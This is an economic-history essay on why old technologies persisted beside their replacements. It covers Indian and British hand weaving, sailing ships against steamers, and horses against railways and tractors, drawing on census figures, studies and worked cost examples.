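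These numbers should be read with care. *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, from NCAER, an economic research council in Delhi, points out that the census finds weavers by looking for households with looms. That includes people who weave only occasionally. Assam has 1,107,428 of the weavers, or 41 per cent, according to the Press Information Bureau's *State/UT-wise number of handloom weavers and allied workers*, and many women there make cloth for their own families. Households also have a reason to be counted, because the government uses the census to issue weavers with identity cards and passbooks for buying yarn, as the Ministry of Textiles' *Fourth All India Handloom Census 2019-2020* (2019) explains.

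The evidence on earnings is clearer. Policy Circle's *Majority of handloom workers earn less than Rs 5,000 per month* reports a minister's answer to parliament that 67.1 per cent of hand-loom households had incomes below 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70. Another 26.2 per cent had between 5,000 and 10,000. Ten years earlier, 99 per cent had been below 5,000, according to Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020). The drop doesn't necessarily mean that households were better off, because consumer prices in India roughly doubled between 2009–10 and 2019–20.

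Some weavers earn much less than the household figures suggest. In his statement *Regarding economic condition of weavers in Bankura Parliamentary Constituency, West Bengal*, Subhas Sarkar, the member of parliament for Bankura, said that weavers there got 20 to 25 rupees for a gamchha, a thin cotton towel, and made two or three a day. That comes to between 40 and 75 rupees a day, which he said was less than the state paid unskilled labourers on public works. The Ministry of Textiles has told parliament that the Minimum Wages Act does not apply to hand weaving, because it is mainly an individual activity in the home.

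### What do buyers sustain, and what does the law?

Government support, along with low wages and loyal customers, helps keep Indian hand looms in use. The government subsidises yarn, runs marketing schemes and, under an Act of 1985, reserves certain products for hand weavers, which power looms may not make. The list of reserved products had 22 kinds at first and now has 11, including certain types of sari, dhoti and towel.

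It is hard to say how many weavers would remain without this support. Allen asks whether policy or low wages explains why hand weaving survives in poor countries today, but leaves the question open. The colonial period offers a partial answer, because for most of it the government gave hand weavers little help and let British cloth in at low duties or none. The weaving that survived must have rested on demand and cheap labour. Since then, wages elsewhere in the economy have risen and power looms have improved, so demand and cheap labour alone might support far fewer weavers now.

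What hand weavers depend on varies by product. A family that wants a hand-woven silk sari for a wedding is paying for the weaver's work, and would probably continue to do so if the reserved list disappeared. A woman in Assam who weaves for her own household doesn't depend on a market at all. Gamchha weavers are in a weaker position because a power loom can make a cotton towel perfectly well. Gamchhas are on the reserved list, yet the weavers in Bankura still earned less than labourers. Reserving a product keeps out power looms, at least where officials enforce the rule, but it doesn't reduce the number of other hand weavers making the same towel or make customers pay more for it.

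The Harris Tweed Act of 1993 reserves the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders in Scotland's Outer Hebrides weave by hand at home, from pure virgin wool dyed and spun in the islands. Anyone may still weave tweed on a power loom, but they cannot sell it under that name. Factories dye and spin the wool for Harris Tweed and finish the cloth, and the weavers use looms driven by pedals.

The Scottish law lets factories make similar cloth as long as they don't call it Harris Tweed, whereas the Indian law restricts what they can make. Harris weavers therefore depend on buyers who care how and where the cloth was woven. The law stops imitators from taking those buyers, but it can't create more demand. Output peaked at about 7.6 million yards in 1966 and fell drastically over the following decades, even though a trade mark already protected the name. There are now a few hundred weavers at most,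 and many of them also keep a croft (a small farm) or have another job.

### What became of the weavers' children?

Hand weaving has survived in India for about two centuries since the power loom, though most hand-weaving households are still very poor. To continue, the trade needs new weavers in each generation despite that poverty. Members of India's parliament have asked whether low incomes were discouraging weavers' children from entering the trade. The Ministry of Textiles replied that the number of hand-loom households rose from 2.78 million to 3.14 million between the last two censuses. That increase doesn't settle the question, because the count includes households regardless of their weavers' ages.

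In Britain, young weavers left the trade first. Hickson, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, believed in 1840 that young men were either earning better wages or abandoning weaving. He thought the old deserved most pity because they had stayed as the trade declined, hoping for better times. This was one official's impression, but English bootmaking, which is better documented, followed a similar course. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tracked the trade's mechanisation through census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it.

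The number of hand weavers fell by 79 per cent in the fifteen years after 1835, too fast for ageing alone to explain. If their ages had been spread evenly between 15 and 60, and nobody new had joined, only a third would have reached 60 in that time. Early deaths would add to the losses, but many weavers must have given up hand weaving in the middle of their working lives. Cotton factories took on another 111,000 people over the same years, though not necessarily former hand weavers.

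For weavers' children, the mill was often the nearest alternative. Some already worked there as helpers to the first power-loom weavers, and boys began to take up machine weaving in larger numbers some years later. Many had few other skills to offer an employer because their parents had been too poor to send them to school. Sons who changed occupation usually stayed close to their father's social position. Zhu (2024), in *Like Father Like Son*, linked census records across England for 1851 to 1911 and estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of a father's advantage or disadvantage in occupational status passed to his son. These figures cover the whole population, but if they held for weavers, a son who left the loom would on average have closed about a third of the gap between his father's status and the average.

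## Why did sailing ships last so long beside steam?

Sailing ships lasted longest on long voyages, as hand looms did where labour was cheap. Steamships were crossing the Atlantic by 1838, yet windjammers (large sailing ships with no engine) still carried grain from Australia to Europe in the 1940s. Wind was free, whereas a steamer's owner had to buy coal and give up cargo space to carry it.

### How coal kept steamers on short routes

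Suppose a steamer can carry 2,000 tons and burns 0.2 tons of coal a mile. On a 3,000-mile leg it needs 600 tons of coal, which leaves room for 1,400 tons of cargo. The owner pays for the coal and also loses the freight on 600 tons of cargo. If a better engine halves fuel use, the ship gives up only 300 tons. With a capacity of *C* tons, fuel use of *f* tons a mile and a leg of *d* miles:

cargo = C − f × d

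| Leg without refuelling | Cargo at 0.2 tons a mile | Cargo at 0.1 tons a mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1,800 tons | 1,900 tons |
| 3,000 miles | 1,400 tons | 1,700 tons |
| 6,000 miles | 800 tons | 1,400 tons |
| 10,000 miles | none | 1,000 tons |

Better engines help most on long legs. Halving fuel use cuts the coal burned for each ton of cargo from 0.43 tons to 0.18 at 3,000 miles, and from 1.5 tons to 0.43 at 6,000 miles. A sailing ship can carry nearly the same cargo at any distance, so steamers could undercut sailing ships on short routes first, and on longer ones only as engines improved.

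The fuel use in this example is realistic for a later steamer. According to Woods (2024) in *The Collier Problem*, the run from the eastern United States round Cape Horn to Coronel in Chile took 1,400 tons of coal for 8,141 nautical miles, or 0.17 tons a mile. Early steamers gave up a larger share of their space to coal than the example suggests. According to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a steamship built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for the coal it burned crossing the Atlantic, and so lost money on freight.

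Some customers would pay extra for speed. For two decades after 1838, Atlantic steamers carried mainly mail, valuable goods and cabin passengers. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) explains that steamers were at first worth their higher costs only on fairly short routes with high, steady demand.

### How much faster were steamers?

The best measurements come from a single port, Barcelona. For *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) collected records of nearly 70,000 voyages there between 1795 and 1915 from arrival notices in a local newspaper. Average speed rose from about 2 knots to 7.5, almost entirely because steamers replaced sailing ships, whose own speed hardly changed. In July the average steamer made 16.8 kilometres an hour and the average sailing ship 4.6. These speeds assume that every ship took the shortest route, but sailing ships had to zigzag when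 heading into the wind, so they moved through the water faster than the figures suggest.

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared voyages from the same port, allowing for the month and year, and found that steam cut journey times by about 70 per cent. But owners may have put steamers on the routes where speed mattered most. Better engines made steamers increasingly common on distant routes, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Barcelona. When the researchers used this change to correct for owners' choices, the estimate fell to 61 per cent.

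Speed also saved money, because shipowners paid for crew and capital by the day, and these made up about half of a steamer's costs. At a sailing ship's pace, a steamer would have taken about two and a half to three and a half times as long, which would have raised its total costs by roughly 80 to 120 per cent. The real increase would probably have been smaller, since a faster engine saves no time in port, but a steamer that slow could still hardly have competed.

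The Barcelona study disputes the common view that steam also made voyages more reliable, because journey times varied more for steamers, relative to their average, than for sailing ships. But merchants cared about how many days late a cargo was, and steamers may still have been more reliable in that sense. Their voyages were 61 to 70 per cent shorter, so their relative variation would have had to be at least two and a half times that of sailing ships for their arrivals to be as spread out in days.

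### How steamers reached the longer routes

The break-even distance is the length of voyage beyond which a sailing ship was cheaper to run than a steamer. Woods puts it at 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 and 8,600 in 1890. Most of the increase seems to have come late. In 1865, according to Kaukiainen, the longest route on which steam could compete was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Dates for individual routes fill in the decades between:

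| Period | How far steam could compete |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 2,500 nautical miles |
| 1860s | About 3,000 miles, including the North Atlantic |
| 1870s | South Asia, through the Suez Canal |
| 1880s | Australia, for emigrants |
| 1890 | 8,600 nautical miles |

Sailing ships lasted so long largely because marine steam engines became efficient only gradually. Early engines used their steam once, at low pressure. Compound engines used it twice, first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger one, and the triple-expansion engines of the early 1880s added a third stage. Each design got more work out of a ton of coal than the one before.

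Kaukiainen reports the economic historian C. Knick Harley's estimates of how distance affected steam's costs in the early 1870s. Moving a million cargo ton-miles cost £100 on a 1,000-mile journey, £111 on a 5,000-mile one and £114 on a 10,000-mile one. Making the voyage ten times as long therefore raised the cost per ton-mile by only 14 per cent. In the worked example, the less efficient steamer had no room for cargo at 10,000 miles, so Harley presumably assumed that ships refuelled on the way. A 14 per cent increase would change the choice between sail and steam only where their costs were already close.

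Refuelling stops saved cargo space, but Harley thought they helped only slightly for most of the period. One reason was the price of coal at remote stations. According to a 1912 American hearing quoted by Woods, steamers bound for Coronel could have refuelled at St Lucia, St Thomas or Montevideo, but coal there was so expensive that most companies preferred to fill cargo space with coal from home. Some routes also had long gaps between stations. Hatton (2025), in *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam*, notes that ships going to Australia by the Cape of Good Hope had no coaling stations for the last 6,000 miles.

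The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, gave steamers a shortcut that sailing ships could not easily use without a tow. It took about 4,000 nautical miles off the voyage from Britain to India, but only about 500 off the voyage to Melbourne or Sydney. The tolls on ships and passengers were also heavy, so most emigrants to Australia kept going round the Cape.

Steam took over emigrant traffic much later on the long route to Queensland than on the shorter one to New York. Steamers brought 1 per cent of passengers to New York in 1852, 45 per cent in 1864 and 97 per cent in 1873. They brought only 0.4 per cent of Queensland's passengers in the 1870s, then 75 per cent in the 1880s. By then, colonial governments were paying steamship lines to carry mail, and refrigeration allowed ships to carry frozen meat home.

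Many companies had tried earlier and failed. Hatton counts 24 lines that planned or started steam services to Australia between 1852 and 1875, and 17 of them operated for less than five years. The most successful early steamer on the route was the *Great Britain*, an iron ship that made 32 voyages with nearly 16,000 passengers. It owed much of its success to its sails and a low purchase price. Its owners had bought it for a fraction of what it cost to build, after it ran aground and ruined the company that built it, and then refitted it until it was closer to a sailing ship with an engine to help.

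### How steam created work for sailing ships

For much of the nineteenth century, steamers were a poor choice for supplying coaling stations because they burned so much of the coal they carried. If the steamer from the worked example took coal to a station 3,000 miles away and returned empty, it would burn 600 tons each way and could deliver only 800 of its 2,000 tons. At 5,000 miles it would burn the whole load. A sailing ship of the same capacity could deliver all 2,000 tons at either distance.

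Steamship owners therefore depended on sailing ships to bring them coal. Woods cites one claim that P&O, a British steamship line, needed 170 of these ships to supply 50 steamers. At least at first, owners who replaced sailing ships on one route had to hire them on another, much as the railway raised demand for horses.

Woods tries to measure this trade from Lloyd's records of lost ships. Of 1,813 sailing ships lost between 1900 and 1904 with a known cargo or ballast, 24.6 per cent carried coal (including a little charcoal and coke) and 27.1 per cent carried timber. Another 15.2 per cent were in ballast, with no cargo. Coal's share of the ships with cargo was 29 per cent. Weighted by ship size, coal was the largest cargo in 1900, at just over 30 per cent.

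Lost ships may not be typical, because coal could catch fire on a long voyage, which would make it more common among wrecks than among cargoes in general. Steamers did not burn all of the coal, since cities and factories also used it. But many of the ships were bound for ports that an American naval directory listed as coaling stations. Those lost on the way to Valparaíso in 1890 could have held up to 14,158 tons, equal to 28 per cent of what the port imported in a year.

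Sailing ships kept doing this work for a surprisingly long time. Most of the steamers lost while carrying coal in 1900 were on trips of under 1,000 miles, and the few on intercontinental trips were far larger than average. In North America, huge schooners with small crews carried coal up the Atlantic coast into the late 1920s.

The long-distance coal trade still could not sustain sailing ships permanently, because it depended on steamers burning too much coal to supply themselves. Each improvement in engines reduced the coal a steamer needed at a station and increased the amount a steam collier could deliver there. Meanwhile, the growing steam fleet kept up demand for coal, so a sailing-ship owner who looked only at his orders in 1900 could easily have missed the danger.

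### Did competition from steam improve sailing ships?

Sailing ships improved too. Emigrant ships took around four months to reach Australia in 1840 and less than three by 1880. Hatton attributes most of the change to larger ships and iron hulls. Captains also learned to sail further south, where the route was shorter and the westerly winds stronger.

A popular theory holds that the threat from steam spurred such improvements. S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist, proposed the idea in the 1930s, and W. H. Ward named it the "sailing-ship effect" in the 1960s. Writers on innovation have since generalized it into a rule that makers of an old technology will suddenly improve it when a new one threatens them. If this rule were reliable, competition from a new technology would help the old one resist replacement.

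Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, re-examined the original case and could not find evidence that competition from steam had spurred improvements in sailing ships. He concluded that merchant sailing ships had modernised before the steamship was an effective competitor. The Australian route fits his timing, since emigrant voyages became much shorter while hardly any emigrants went by steam. But shipbuilders could see what steamers were doing on the Atlantic, and might have acted before steamers reached their own trade.

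De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, came to the opposite conclusion, reporting from a new statistical analysis that the effect did occur. Between these two studies, Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, analysed the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamers from 1865 to 1914. They used a standard test of whether growth in one kind of ship helped to predict growth in the other a year later, and found no link in either direction. A second test, which allowed for more complicated relationships, found that one kind of ship led and the other followed. This result deserves some caution because the second test came after the first had found nothing, and both used only 50 years of data.

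Average tonnage is also a doubtful measure of improvement. Steamers first took over short routes, where small sailing ships did much of the work. As owners scrapped the small ships, the average size of those remaining would have risen even if shipbuilders had learned nothing. Advances in the iron industry made iron hulls possible, and builders of sailing ships might have adopted them without any threat from steam.

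The sailing-ship effect therefore remains unproved. Sailing ships did improve, at least on ocean routes, and this helped delay their replacement, but steam engines improved faster.

### The end of commercial sail

As sailing ships lost their shorter routes, their owners used them mostly for long voyages with bulk cargoes such as grain, coal, guano and nitrates. A buyer of nitrates rarely minded waiting a few extra weeks. But sailing-ship owners still had to match falling freight rates, just as hand weavers had to match the price of factory cloth. Harley (1988), in *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, found that British rates declined only modestly before 1850 and then rapidly as metal steamships came into use.

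The world's sailing fleet was still large in 1900, at least 5 million net register tons (a measure of cargo space), judging by Woods's figures for ships lost that year. But steamers made more voyages a year. By a contemporary rule of thumb, one ton of steam shipping carried as much in a year as three tons of sail in 1880 and four in 1900, so 5 million tons of sail could carry about as much as 1.25 million tons of steam.

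The same problem affects counts of ships. By 1910 steamers made up over 80 per cent of arrivals in Barcelona, and sailing ships less than a fifth. In 1915 the average steamer there was nearly six times the size of the average sailing ship. If that ratio also held in 1910, sailing ships made up at most about 4 per cent of the tonnage.

Historians disagree about when sail stopped being commercially viable. *Break-Even Distance* puts sail's downfall in the 1890s. Woods puts the turning point on most routes between 1910 and 1915, which fits better with the number of windjammers still at work in 1900. The Panama Canal opened in 1914 and let steamers avoid Cape Horn on one of sail's last strong routes, cutting the voyage from New York to Coronel from 8,141 nautical miles to 4,821.

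A few windjammers kept sailing for another generation because an owner could keep an existing ship working as long as freight covered its running costs. Gustaf Erikson, a shipowner from the Åland Islands in Finland, bought old ones cheaply and used them to bring Australian grain to Europe. Two ships from his fleet, *Pamir* and *Passat*, made the last of these voyages in 1949.

### Who still uses sails?

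Most sailing today is for leisure, and the people aboard usually pay for the experience, but some small vessels still earn money under sail. In 2024 the International Windship Association, a trade body, counted ten small cruise ships with traditional rigs and dozens of small cargo and fishing vessels, according to Offshore Energy's *IWSA reveals threefold increase in wind propulsion installations*.

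A few firms sell sail transport to customers who want cleaner shipping. One of them runs *Grain de Sail II*, a cargo ship that crosses the Atlantic from France. Its captain, Yann Jourdan, told Fortune (2024) that he would earn perhaps four times as much on fuel-powered ships. He accepts the lower pay because he wants to tell his son that he did something about shipping's emissions. He can make a living under sail, but few sailors with other offers would want to work for so much less.

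Much larger ships have also begun to use the wind. More than 100 large commercial vessels had wind propulsion equipment by June 2026, up from 21 in May 2022, according to Marine Link's *Wind-Powered Cargo Ships Pass the 100-Vessel Milestone* (2026). They had over 230 devices in total. Tankers and bulk carriers led adoption, and only six of the ships ran mainly on wind. In August, Marine Link's *IWSA Releases SMM Wind Propulsion Route to Highlight Decarbonization Solutions* (2026) put their combined capacity at over six million deadweight tons. The world's merchant fleet has more than 100,000 ships, by Fortune's count, so only about one in a thousand has this equipment.

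A rotor sail is a tall cylinder on deck, spun by a motor. As wind blows past, the spin makes the air move faster on one side than the other, and the resulting difference in pressure pushes the ship along. Other ships use rigid wings, kites or hollow "suction sails". The *Spirit of Toulouse*, a new ship that will carry aircraft parts for Airbus, has six rotor sails, each 35 metres tall.

Fuel savings vary greatly with the design of the ship:

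| Ship | Wind equipment | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| *Maersk Pelican* | Two rotor sails | 8.2 per cent of fuel over a year |
| *Pyxis Ocean* | Two large wings | About 3 tonnes of fuel a day |
| *Neoliner Origin* | Two sail rigs as main propulsion | 66 per cent of fuel in its first year |

The first two figures come from *Wind-Assisted Shipping Gains Ground as Airbus RoRo Adds Rotor Sails* (Schuler, 2026). Outside experts validated the *Maersk Pelican* result, while the *Pyxis Ocean* figure comes from Cargill, a commodities company that has used the ship. Very low-sulphur fuel oil cost $834 a tonne in Singapore in November 2026, so three tonnes a day would be worth about $2,500.

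*Neoliner Origin* entered service in October 2025 and made nine round trips between France and North America in its first year. The Maritime Executive's *Wind-Powered Ro-Ro Neoliner Origin Proves 70% Fuel Reduction in First Year* (2026) reports that it saved 3,502 tonnes of fuel against an industry benchmark. If that was a saving of 66 per cent, the ship still burned about 1,800 tonnes. Its owner, Neoline, had hoped to save 80 per cent, but faults in the rig limited how often the crew could use all the sails. On its 2026 voyages, the ship used 62 to 67 per cent less fuel than a simulated ship of the same size without sails.

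It is unclear whether the ship saves money. Neoline has not disclosed how much extra the ship cost to build or how much it spends maintaining the sails, according to Marine Link's *Neoliner Origin* (2026).

### Is wind assistance a surviving niche?

Wind assistance is better described as a new technology that uses an old source of energy. On most of these ships the engine still provides most of the power, and owners add wind equipment to reduce fuel costs. Gavin Allwright, who heads the International Windship Association, says shipping no longer sees wind as a "romantic throwback". He has an interest in saying so, but the engineering supports him, since a windjammer sailor would recognise little on a tanker with rotor sails.

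*Neoliner Origin* is a harder case because it has actual sails and gets most of its propulsion from them. It can exceed 15 knots with its engine stopped. But its rig is a new design from the French shipyard Chantiers de l'Atlantique, and the ship did not come from a trade that had kept using large sailing cargo ships. *Grain de Sail II* comes closer to giving the old way of working a niche, since its customers are partly paying for how their goods travel.

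The revival of wind propulsion shows that replacement can partly reverse when costs change. Ship & Bunker's *Econowind Marks 10th Anniversary with Over 170 VentoFoil Wind Propulsion Units Sold* (2026) links the growing demand to higher fuel costs and European emissions rules. Wind is worth more when fuel costs are high, as they were for early steamers, which burned a lot of coal.

The return of wind power to shipping has done much less for sailors. Econowind, a Dutch company, found that its early wind devices needed technicians on board to operate them. It later sold versions with automated controls.

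## Why did horses survive the railway but not the engine?

Horse numbers grew for most of the railway age. The United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, according to The Victorian Web, though by then trains had carried most long-distance traffic for decades. Engines, unlike the railway, then replaced horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million by 1960.

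Horses survived the railway because trains could replace them only in hauling goods and people between stations. Lorries, cars and tractors could eventually do nearly everything a horse did.

### How the railway made work for horses

Coaches that ran alongside a railway lost their passengers almost at once. In early 1830, before the line opened, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A year later there were four, and two years after that only one. *A horse-drawn society?* (richardjohnbr, 2008) gives these figures and also reports that Doncaster, where long-distance coaches changed horses, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years of railway links.

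But a railway ends at the station, and passengers and parcels still had to reach a door. Every extra train meant more short trips by cab, omnibus and cart. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, who called Victorian England "a horse drawn society", wrote in *The Rise of Respectable Society* that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". He put the growth in horse-drawn road traffic at three- or fourfold. The numbers of British transport horses in richardjohnbr's account grew slightly faster:

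| Year | Horses in commercial passenger transport | Horses pulling freight |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 103,000 | 161,000 |
| 1891 | no figure | 500,000 |
| 1901 | 464,000 | 702,000 |
| 1911 | no figure | 832,000 |

The two groups together rose from 264,000 in 1851 to 1,166,000 in 1901, a 4.4-fold increase. Railways don't account for all of this growth, because towns were also growing and more people could afford to ride. London had 600 omnibuses in 1839 and 1,300 by 1850, as richardjohnbr notes in a later essay, and each one needed 11 horses a day. Breeders seem to have had trouble keeping up with demand. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for the kind of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, a rise of 23 per cent.

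Railway companies themselves owned many horses, which they used to deliver goods and move wagons around their yards. The number peaked at 27,826 in 1913, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016). One British railway still had as many horses as locomotives in 1924 (Edgerton, *The Shock of the Old*, 2008).

The number of horses on British farms also rose, from 939,693 in 1871 to 1,089,418 in 1901, according to figures reproduced by A Vision of Britain, even though farmers were ploughing less land by the end of that period. Evans (1951), in *Horses on Farms Today*, explains the increase partly by new harvesting machines, such as mowers and self-binders, which horses pulled. Steam did little to replace horses in the fields. A steam traction engine weighed more than 30,000 pounds with its boiler empty, and it tended to sink on all but the driest soils.

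### Why towns gave up horses before farms did

Town horses disappeared first and quickly. The United States had 3.45 million non-farm horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Chicago had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles in 1916 and fewer than 2,000 in 1940, according to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*. By 1950 it had 329. Older residents remember these belonging to people who searched alleys for rags and scrap metal. In the City of London, horses pulled 77 per cent of incoming vehicles in 1911 and less than 1 per cent by 1949.

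Figures for all British horses are less certain. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, reprints a passage saying that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below 2 million by 1924. Official censuses reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, counted 2.08 million horses in Great Britain in 1920 and 1.89 million in 1924. The two sources roughly agree for 1924, but the 1901 peak is harder to check, and the First World War killed several hundred thousand British horses between those dates.

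A town horse usually did one job, pulling a vehicle along a street. Motor lorries could do all of that job once they were reliable and the streets were fit for them. A farm horse ploughed, harrowed, planted, weeded, mowed and hauled at different times of year, so replacing it took either one machine that could do all of those things or several machines.

### What early tractors could not do

The first commercial petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008) describes how manufacturers brought the weight down. By the time Henry Ford launched the mass-produced Fordson in 1917, tractors weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395 in 1922.

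Early tractors were excellent at ploughing but could not cultivate, which means dragging small blades between rows of growing maize or cotton to kill the weeds. Their bodies sat too low and their steel wheels were too big, so for a while farmers kept using horses for this work. Ploughing took about 60 per cent of the power a wheat farm needed in a year, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing. A tractor could replace those extra horses, but the farmer still needed the others for the rest of the year.

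Engineers closed the gaps one at a time:

| Work that still needed horses | What let a tractor do it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the moving parts of towed machines | Power take-off, a shaft turned by the engine | 1920s |
| Cultivating between growing rows | The McCormick-Deering Farmall, light and high off the ground | 1924 |
| Hauling, and moving between distant fields | Rubber tyres | 1932 |
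| Work on farms with a single horse or mule | A small, cheap "one plow" tractor | 1934 |

The power take-off let a tractor's engine drive the machine it towed, which had previously drawn its power from one of its own wheels as it rolled. Rubber tyres made tractors up to 50 per cent more efficient at pulling in some uses and reduced the vibration that wore them out. Smaller changes, such as better air filters, also helped. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, recalled that without better filters his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.

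Farmers adopted the new designs quickly. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 per cent of American tractor sales in 1935 to 85 per cent in 1940. Within six years of the first rubber tyres, 95 per cent of new tractors had them. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the most detailed study of the change, concludes that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

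### The long period with both

Many farmers kept their horses after they bought a tractor. The percentages of American farms with each kind of power were:

| | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractors only | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still had draft animals. Some farmers kept them out of habit or affection, but Olmstead and Rhode think most kept them for jobs the tractor couldn't yet do. Many farms with neither a tractor nor draft animals probably hired a contractor. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work on other people's land, so a farmer could give up horses without buying a tractor.

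Counting farms overstates the horse's importance. More than half of all American farms still relied on animals alone in 1940, but tractors already supplied 65 per cent of the pulling power. Their share had been 11 per cent in 1920 and reached 97 per cent in 1960. Large farms bought tractors first, and farmers who bought one often took on more land to make use of it. In an Illinois survey of 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, by an average of about 120 acres.

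### Why farmers stopped breeding horses

The shift looks even faster when measured by the power farmers were adding. Horses supplied about 60 per cent of farm pulling power in 1930, but from the mid-1920s they made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new capacity, except at the bottom of the Depression. Harley's advice about ships, to watch new purchases instead of everything in service, also applies to horses.

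Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the tractor's spread as a problem of replacing capital. A horse is a durable asset, and someone has to pay to raise it for about three years before it can do a full day's work. The decision to breed depends on a ratio:

q = price of a grown horse / cost of raising one

"Dobbin's q" is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. The name is a play on Tobin's q, the general version of this ratio in economics. Suppose a colt costs $120 to raise and a grown horse sells for $80. Then q is 0.67, and a breeder loses $40 on every colt. But farmers keep the horses they already own as long as the animals' work covers their upkeep, so breeding can collapse while many horses are still working on farms.

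That is roughly what happened. In the early 1920s q fell sharply, and colts fell with it as a share of all horses and mules. From yearly changes in both between 1914 and 1960, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent drop in q cut the share of colts by about 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s, most of six important breeding states had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. Maintaining the horse and mule population would have taken about 1.3 million colts a year, but in 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half that number.

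With so few young animals, the average age of American horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Young horses later became scarce on English farms too, falling from 91 under a year old for every 1,000 working horses in 1939 to 35 in 1950. In both countries, much of the decline was settled years before it appeared in the total count, because farmers were raising too few replacements.

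### How falling prices hid the tractor's advantage

Many earlier studies compared the cost of horses and tractors and found little difference. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this near tie came from the market for horses. The horses already existed, so when farmers wanted fewer of them, their price fell until someone was willing to buy them. The similar costs therefore don't show that the tractor was only slightly better, or that the two were evenly matched for decades.

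Suppose a tractor can do a farm's work for $500 a year, including the cost of buying it, and a team of horses needs $400 a year in feed and care. A farmer would pay up to $100 a year for the use of the team. If a better tractor does the work for $450, the team is worth only $50 a year, and its price falls to match. At market prices, the full cost of using horses therefore equals that of using a tractor both before and after the improvement. This remains true until the tractor costs less than $400 a year, when it would be the cheaper choice even if the team were free.

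Adjusted for inflation, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, because there were fewer horses to eat it and tractors helped farmers grow more. In 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland, of which 79 million fed farm animals and the rest fed animals in towns and mines. The total fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960.

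Cheap horses slowed the tractor most in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet the price of horses there had halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities were getting rid of animals, and southern farmers could buy them. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to reduce the number for sale nearby.

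### If feed became cheaper, why couldn't horses pay their way?

The passage in The Geography of Transport Systems, taken from the economist Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, argues that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that it "did not pay for their feed". This is puzzling because feed, a horse's largest expense, was getting cheaper, which should have helped horses keep their jobs.

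Part of the answer is that a horse needs more than feed. Adams (1926), in *Cost of Work Horses on California Farms*, worked out a year's upkeep in detail from interviews with farmers. These are the averages for 665 horses on dairy and field-crop farms in 1922:

| Item | Cost per horse |
|---|---|
| Feed | $89.80 |
| Feeding, grooming and cleaning | $22.52 |
| Depreciation | $12.30 |
| Stabling | $11.27 |
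| Risk of death | $7.39 |
| Harness and other equipment | $7.11 |
| Interest on the horse's value | $6.72 |
| Shoeing, vets and medicine | $5.05 |
| Taxes | $1.42 |
| **Total** | **$163.58** |

Feed was 55 per cent of the total. Its share was higher on Illinois farms between 1913 and 1918, at 72 per cent (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, *The Horse and the Tractor*, 1921), and in Evans's English survey of 1949–50, at 69 per cent. The English figure leaves out stabling, interest and depreciation, so it overstates feed's share of the full cost.

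If the price of feed had halved and nothing else had changed, the Californian horse would have cost $118.68 a year, 27 per cent less. The other costs limited how much cheap feed could help, but the saving would still have been substantial, so they can't explain by themselves why horses lost out.

A bigger problem was that the tractor took over some of the horse's hours. Adams found that owners saved little when their horses were idle. The Californian horses worked an average of 1,672 hours a year, at a cost of 9.8 cents an hour. Halving the price of feed would have cut that to 7.1 cents. But if a tractor had then taken over more than 27 per cent of those hours, each remaining hour would have cost more than 9.8 cents.

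In an extreme case from the English survey, three farms with two horses each worked them for an average of only 77 hours per horse in 1949–50, compared with an average of 533 for all horses surveyed. The owners kept them on grass and spent little on them, £15 9s a year per horse compared with the average of £26 4s. Upkeep was 41 per cent below average but hours were 86 per cent below, so an hour's work cost 4s instead of 1s.

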